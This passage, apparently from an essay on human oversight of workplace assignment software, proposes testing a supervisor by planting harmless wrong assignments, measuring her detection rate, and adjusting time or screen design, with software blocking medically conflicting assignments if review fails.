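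Until there is an agreed method, a plant could use harmless test errors here too. If the supervisor catches 30 of 40 wrong assignments planted in her lists, her detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. The Act does not specify whether that is enough. The answer should depend on whether a missed error would leave a worker bored for a day or injure their back.

The plant can learn more by varying the conditions. If the supervisor catches 75% of the errors in ten minutes but 95% in thirty, she is competent but needs more time, which is the employer's responsibility to provide. If extra time doesn't help but showing each worker's medical restrictions next to the assignment does, the provider should change the screen. If neither helps, the plant shouldn't count her approval as a safeguard, and the software has to block any assignment that conflicts with a medical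 restriction.
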